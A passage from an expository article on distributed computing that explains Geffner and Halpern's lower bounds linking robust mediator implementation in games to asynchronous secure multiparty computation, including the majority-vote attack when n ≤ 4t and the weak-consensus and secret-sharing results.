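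Secrecy follows from the bet. If everything the coalition has seen by the end of the conversation made some list of inputs more likely than the output and the coalition's own inputs alone do, the members could all bet on that list and expect to gain, or to harm the others if k = 0. So no list can have become more likely, and since the probabilities must still add up to 1, none can have become less likely either.

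The coalition's observations are therefore independent of the honest inputs, given its own inputs and the value of f. An ideal adversary who saw only those inputs and that value could have produced anything the coalition's members output. If the players output only the reported result from their actions, the protocol securely computes f. The protocol in which everyone broadcasts their input is no longer an equilibrium, because deviators can wait for the broadcasts and then bet with certainty.

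The honest players also can't punish anyone under these payoffs. A punishment in Abraham and colleagues' sense would have to push every deviator below the equilibrium payoff of 0, but a deviator can always declare R and make no guess. If the others then spoil the computation, the deviator gets 1. If the result is valid, the deviator gets 0, because a bet counts only if everyone who declared R or M makes the same guess. The game therefore doesn't contradict the lower threshold for games with a punishment.

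### Exactly t malicious agents, or at most t

Only coalitions of exactly k+t players can bet, so the proof establishes secrecy only against coalitions of that size. The reduction therefore yields (k+t)-strict secure computation rather than the full guarantee. Geffner and Halpern show that a protocol can be secure against t malicious agents without being secure against fewer.

Geffner and Halpern came to the question partly through an ambiguity in the 1993 definition by Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich. The definition required an ideal adversary to match each real one but did not say that both must control the same agents, which they believe was the intention. Read literally, it gives a weaker notion, t-weak secure computation, in which if the real adversary controls a set T of at most t agents, the ideal one may control any set of exactly t agents that contains T.

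The strict and weak notions are equivalent. If a protocol is t-strictly secure and fewer than t agents are malicious, we can add honest agents to the malicious set until it has t members, while the added agents keep following the protocol. This doesn't change the run, and strict security guarantees an ideal adversary for the enlarged set, which is all that weak security requires. Conversely, if exactly t agents are malicious, the only set of t agents that contains them is the malicious set itself, so weak security implies strict security.

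Full security is stronger because an ideal adversary that controls fewer agents may be allowed to learn less. Geffner and Halpern illustrate this with secret sharing, for any t > 1 and n > 4t. Each agent's input includes a secret and a polynomial of degree t−1 that encodes it. The function f outputs one share of every secret for every agent, and masks each share with a random value that only the recipient knows.

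With t = 2 and nine agents, each polynomial is a line. One agent can unmask a single point on each line, which reveals nothing about the secrets, but two cooperating agents have two points on each line and can work out every secret in the computation.

Suppose the agents compute f with a secure protocol, and then every agent whose input counted broadcasts their secret. Two malicious agents learn nothing new, because they could already deduce the secrets from the output, but a single malicious agent learns secrets that the output alone would not have revealed. The protocol is therefore 2-strictly secure but not 2-secure.

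The weaker guarantee is enough for the lower bound, provided that some f cannot be computed even with strict security. Because the older theorem concerns full security, Geffner and Halpern cannot simply cite it.

### Recovering the full guarantee

Geffner and Halpern also sketch a variant for t = 0 that recovers full k-secure computation. Any group of up to k players may bet, so smaller coalitions can profit from leaks too. This brings back the problem of the hidden partner who behaves honestly and passes on their input. To solve it, whenever a group guesses correctly, everyone outside it loses a large amount, for example n times the winnings, so a hidden partner loses more than the bettors gain.

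Geffner and Halpern state the result for strongly (k,0)-robust equilibria and say that the ordinary version wouldn't work, because a player might accept a loss to help others. But under their own definitions, the sketch seems to fit the ordinary version better. Strong robustness fails as soon as one coalition member gains, so a bettor whose partner accepts a loss would break it. For ordinary robustness to fail, every member must gain, which is impossible when the coalition as a whole loses.

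The 2019 paper had presented its result as a generalization of secure computation, and Geffner and Halpern offer the variant as the formal proof of this. For every function f and every t < n/2, they describe a game in which replacing the mediator would give a t-secure computation of f. The 1993 theorem that n > 4t agents can securely compute any function would then follow from the 2019 protocol.

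None of this gives a general reduction from (k+t)-secure computation to (k,t)-robust mediators when some deviators may be malicious. Geffner and Halpern wrote in their 2021 preprint that there did not seem to be one, and in the journal version they describe whether one exists as an open problem.

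## Why a quarter of the agents can defeat the computation

Geffner and Halpern complete the argument from the betting game by showing that 4t agents cannot compute a majority vote even with strict security, which covers groups of exactly t malicious agents. Each agent submits a 0 or a 1, and the output is 1 if there are at least as many 1s as 0s. A missing vote counts for neither side.

The smallest case has four agents, one of whom may be malicious. Suppose some protocol securely computes the majority for them. Agent 3 can then sometimes make an honest agent output 1 even though everyone's true input is 0.

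### Three honest runs

The scheduler can give agents 1, 2 and 3 turns in rotation and deliver their messages promptly, while giving agent 4 no turn until the others have had N turns each. The others must finish with probability 1 even if agent 4 stays silent, so if N is large enough, there is a positive chance that all three finish before agent 4 moves. This schedule is allowed because agent 4 eventually gets its turns.

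Runs A, B and C below use this scheduler, and all the agents in them are honest. The last row shows the inputs for the attack.

| Run | Inputs of agents 1 to 4 | Votes if agents 1 to 3 count | Votes if all four count | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 1 | two 1s, one 0 | three 1s, one 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | two 1s, one 0 | three 1s, one 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | two 1s, one 0 | three 1s, one 0 | 1 |
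| Attack | 0, 0, 0, 0, but agent 3 claims 1 | one 1, two 0s | one 1, three 0s | 0 |

The definition of security also allows a computation that leaves out an agent other than agent 4. The correct outputs stay the same, because runs A, B and C always have at least two 1s and at most one 0, and the attack always has at least two 0s and at most one 1.

Let A be a run in which agents 1, 2 and 3 all output 1 within N turns. Agent 1 has input 1 and sees the output 1 in both run A and run B. Since it must not learn anything more about the other inputs, nothing it sees in run A can rule out run B's inputs, which are 1, 1, 0, 1. Otherwise a malicious agent 1 could announce that the inputs were not 1, 1, 0, 1, which no ideal adversary could know.

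So there is a run B in which agent 1 has the same view as in run A, with the same random bits and the same messages in the same order. The scheduler's view is the same too, because a malicious agent 1 could be working with the scheduler. By the same reasoning, there is a run C in which agent 2 has the same view as in run B, because agent 2 holds a 1 in both.

Agent 1's view includes everything that agents 1 and 2 say to each other, so their conversation is the same in A and B. Agent 2's view also includes it, so it is the same in B and C. Their conversation is therefore the same in A and C, even though their inputs are swapped. The proof needs run B because neither agent has the same input in A and C, so secrecy can't connect those two runs directly.

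### Agent 3's attack

Now let everyone's true input be 0. Agent 2 then has the same input as in run A, and agent 1 has the same input as in run C. Agent 3 sends agent 2 the same messages as in run A and sends agent 1 the same messages as in run C. It can prepare both sets of messages in advance.

Suppose agent 2 draws the same random bits as in run A, and agent 1 the same as in run C. On its first turn, each sends what it sent in that run. Because their conversation is the same in A and C, each then receives from the other what it received before. This continues turn by turn, so agent 2 sees exactly what it saw in run A and outputs 1 within N turns, although the only correct output is 0.

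The attack rarely works. If agents 1 and 2 use 20 random bits each, the chance that all 40 have the required values is about one in a trillion. But any positive probability of success is a contradiction, because secure computation requires exactly the same distribution of outputs as with a mediator, and with a mediator honest agents would never output 1 here.

Geffner and Halpern state that agents 1 and 2 both output 1, but agent 2's error is enough. It is also the only error they establish directly, because they choose run A so that everyone finishes within N turns but don't show the same for run C.

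With a clock, the attack would fail because agent 4 would take part from the start. Its messages would have to match what agent 2 sees in run A and what agent 1 sees in run C, but agent 3 cannot control what agent 4 sends.

### From four agents to n

If n is between 3t and 4t, groups can take the place of single agents. Groups 1, 2 and 3 have t members each, and group 4 has the remaining n−3t. Group 3 is malicious, and the scheduler delays group 4. Since group 4 has at most t members, the others must be able to finish without it. If n were larger than 4t, group 4 would have more than t members, and the others could wait to hear from some of them before finishing.

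The proof uses n ≥ 3t to show that the output is 1 whenever everyone is honest and at most t agents hold 0. Strict security doesn't directly cover runs without malicious agents, so Geffner and Halpern take a set of t agents that includes everyone who holds 0, and treat its members as malicious agents who follow the protocol. At least n−t inputs count, and at least n−2t of them are 1s from agents outside the set. There are at most t 0s, so there are at least as many 1s as 0s if n−2t ≥ t, or equivalently n ≥ 3t.

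This settles the output of the agents outside the set. We can then treat t agents outside the set as malicious instead. All the remaining agents must agree, so the agents in the original set output 1 too.

With five agents and t = 2, n is just below 3t, and the count can be wrong. The computation may use only three inputs, and if two of these are 0s, the output is 0.

The attack needs n > 3t. When everyone's true input is 0, the computation may include t false 1s and as few as n−2t honest 0s. A tie gives 1, so the 0s are sure to win only if n−2t > t. With three agents and one deviator, for example, one false 1 can tie with one honest 0. Geffner and Halpern include n = 3t in their statement about majority, but the vote count doesn't support it. Their theorem about mediators is unaffected, because their other construction also covers n = 3(k+t).

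They leave open whether agents can compute every function with strict security when 2t < n < 3t.

### Smaller groups and weak consensus

For k+t+1 < n ≤ 3(k+t), Geffner and Halpern use a problem called weak consensus. Each agent starts with a bit, and a protocol solves the problem for up to t malicious agents if it meets two conditions:

- All honest agents output the same bit.
- If every agent is honest and they all start with the same bit, they output that bit.

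Ordinary Byzantine agreement is harder than weak consensus, because honest agents who all start with the same bit must output it even when malicious agents are present. Leslie Lamport proved in 1983 that even weak consensus is impossible when n ≤ 3t.

In the game for this case, each player declares G (good) or R (rational) and chooses a bit. The payoffs depend on how many players declare R:

- If more than k+t players declare R, everyone gets 1.
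- If exactly k+t players declare R and the others don't all choose the same bit, everyone gets 1.
- Otherwise everyone gets 0.

If k = 0, the payoff of 1 becomes −1, because the deviators then want to do harm rather than profit.

The mediator waits for the first bit to arrive and sends it to everyone. Honest players declare G and choose that bit. There are at most k+t deviators, so at most k+t players declare R. The deviators can't make honest players disagree, because the mediator sends every honest player the same bit. So the mediator's strategy is a robust equilibrium, and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

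Suppose the players have a robust cheap-talk strategy that implements the mediator. If everyone is honest and starts with the same bit, the mediator could send only that bit, so the players must also choose it without the mediator.

Suppose some group of at most k+t deviators could make two honest players choose different bits. Since n > k+t+1, we can add players to the group until it has exactly k+t members, leaving out the two who disagree. The added players follow the protocol until the end, when they and the original deviators all declare R. The two honest players see no difference, so they still disagree. Whatever these two declare, at least k+t players declare R, and everyone gets 1 whether the number is exactly k+t or higher.

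If k = 0, everyone gets −1 instead, which violates immunity. If k > 0, the malicious members can follow the protocol unless a rational partner signals them to start deviating. Everyone gets 0 without the signal, but the rational members have a chance of getting 1 with it, so they all expect to gain, which violates resilience. A robust strategy must therefore keep the honest players in agreement, and so it solves weak consensus. Lamport's bound rules this out when n ≤ 3(k+t).

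Cheap-talk strategies, however, can be randomized. According to Abraham and colleagues, Lamport's result covered only deterministic protocols with bounded running time. In their 2008 paper on lower bounds, they extended the result to randomized protocols with finite expected running time.

Geffner and Halpern divide the agents into three groups of at most k+t and arrange many copies of the groups in a large ring, where every agent follows the protocol. Half of the ring starts with 1 and the other half with 0. Agents deep inside the 1 half are likely to finish before the 0s can affect them. The run looks to them like one in which everyone is honest and starts with 1, so they output 1. Agents deep inside the other half output 0 for the same reason.

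Two neighboring groups somewhere between them must fail to agree. These two groups see exactly what they would see if only they were honest and a malicious third group were simulating the rest of the ring. The malicious group has to guess the honest agents' random bits to do this, but it has a positive chance of guessing right.

An asynchronous protocol only has to finish with probability 1, which doesn't guarantee a finite expected running time. But the ring argument seems to need only that honest runs finish with probability 1, since one can use a larger ring for a slower protocol.

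Weak consensus also gives a bound for full secure computation. Let f output the bit of the lowest-numbered agent whose input counts. If n > t, at least one input counts, so agents who securely compute f also solve weak consensus. Geffner and Halpern use this function for n = t+1, but the reasoning works for every n from t+1 to 3t. This reasoning and the majority argument together prove the older result that n agents cannot securely compute every function when t < n ≤ 4t.

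### Earlier proofs of the 4t bound

In their preprint, Geffner and Halpern say that three earlier works "proved or claimed" this older result. In *Asynchronous secure computations with optimal resilience* (1994), Ben-Or, Kelmer and Rabin mainly showed that n > 3t agents can compute any function if they accept an exponentially small chance of error. They also claimed a lower bound for verifiable secret sharing, but only sketched the proof.

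Canetti's proof in *Studies in Secure Multiparty Computation and Applications* (1995) uses the same basic plan as the majority argument. The scheduler keeps the fourth agent out, and a malicious third agent deceives the other two. Geffner and Halpern found two gaps in this proof.

One gap is the claim that the agents' conversations must be independent of their inputs. A conversation can depend on the output, which depends on the inputs. For example, the agents could finish the computation and then run Gabriel Bracha's 1984 consensus protocol on the result. Their messages would then reveal the output, which is harmless because all the agents are supposed to learn it.

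The other gap concerns deceiving two agents at once. Canetti shows that, for any conversation between agents 1 and 2, agent 3 can make agent 1 output some value a and can make agent 2 output some value b. It doesn't follow that agent 3 can do both in the same run. If a and b differ and the agents finish with a consensus protocol, agent 3 can't, because consensus would make their outputs equal.

The majority argument avoids both problems. The output is 1 in all three honest runs, so a conversation can be the same in each even if it depends on the output. Agent 3 doesn't try to make the honest agents disagree, so a final round of consensus wouldn't protect them. Geffner and Halpern report that Canetti agreed in private communication that the thesis proof has a nontrivial problem and needs a different technique.

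### Protocols that may never finish

Abraham, Dolev and Stern (2020), in *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience*, rigorously proved the 1994 claim about verifiable secret sharing. In this task, a dealer distributes a secret among the agents without revealing it, and the agents later reconstruct it. Once an honest agent has completed the sharing phase, even a malicious dealer can no longer change the value the agents will reconstruct.

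The 1994 sketch covered only error-free protocols whose two phases finish in a fixed number of rounds. The 2020 theorem removes both restrictions. If n ≤ 4t, no protocol can finish with probability 1 while also keeping the secret perfectly hidden during sharing and reconstructing it correctly with a probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin. A coin toss would guess a one-bit secret with probability 1/2. A protocol that meets the last two conditions must therefore have a non-zero chance of never finishing.

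The proof combines two attacks in a system with a dealer and three other agents. In one attack, the dealer is malicious and the scheduler delays agent 3 during the sharing phase. The dealer tries to make agent 1 see a run in which the secret is 0, while agent 2 sees one in which it is 1. The protocol must keep both agents from learning the secret during this phase, so their messages to each other don't expose the deception. But the dealer has to guess their random bits, so the attack rarely works. When it does, the dealer goes silent and the other three agents reconstruct a value. There must then be a value, 0 or 1, that agent 3 outputs at most half the time. Suppose it is 0.

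In the other attack, the dealer is honest and shares a 0, but agent 2 is malicious. Agent 2 follows the protocol during the sharing phase, then acts as if the secret had been 1, inventing a history that fits its real conversation with agent 1. The scheduler delays the dealer's messages. Agents 1 and 3 can't distinguish this from a successful attack by the dealer, so agent 3 recovers the correct value at most about half the time. This attack works almost every time because agent 2 doesn't need to guess anyone else's random bits. The theorem therefore holds even for protocols with a large chance of error, whereas the majority argument rules out only exact ones.

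The theorem is consistent with the ε-implementations that work for n > 3(k+t) players, because those implementations are allowed to run forever with a small probability. As Abraham and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, the error in the 1994 protocol includes an exponentially small chance of not finishing. If players get stuck with probability δ and otherwise match the mediator exactly, the total difference between the two distributions over actions is at most 2δ, whatever the stuck players do. An ε-implementation can therefore run forever with probability ε/2.

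However, allowing a protocol to run forever would not make exact computation possible. Agent 3's attack on the majority vote would still work against a protocol that never made an error or leaked information, as long as an honest run had a positive chance of finishing.

Some tasks, such as consensus, avoid the problem. Bracha's consensus protocol finishes with probability 1 whenever n > 3t, although the expected number of messages grows exponentially with n. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *An Almost-Surely Terminating Polynomial Protocol for Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience*, reduced this to a polynomial number. They used a weaker form of secret sharing that sometimes fails, but each failure causes at least one honest agent to ignore a malicious agent from then on. There can be fewer than n² such failures, so malicious agents can't disrupt the protocol forever.
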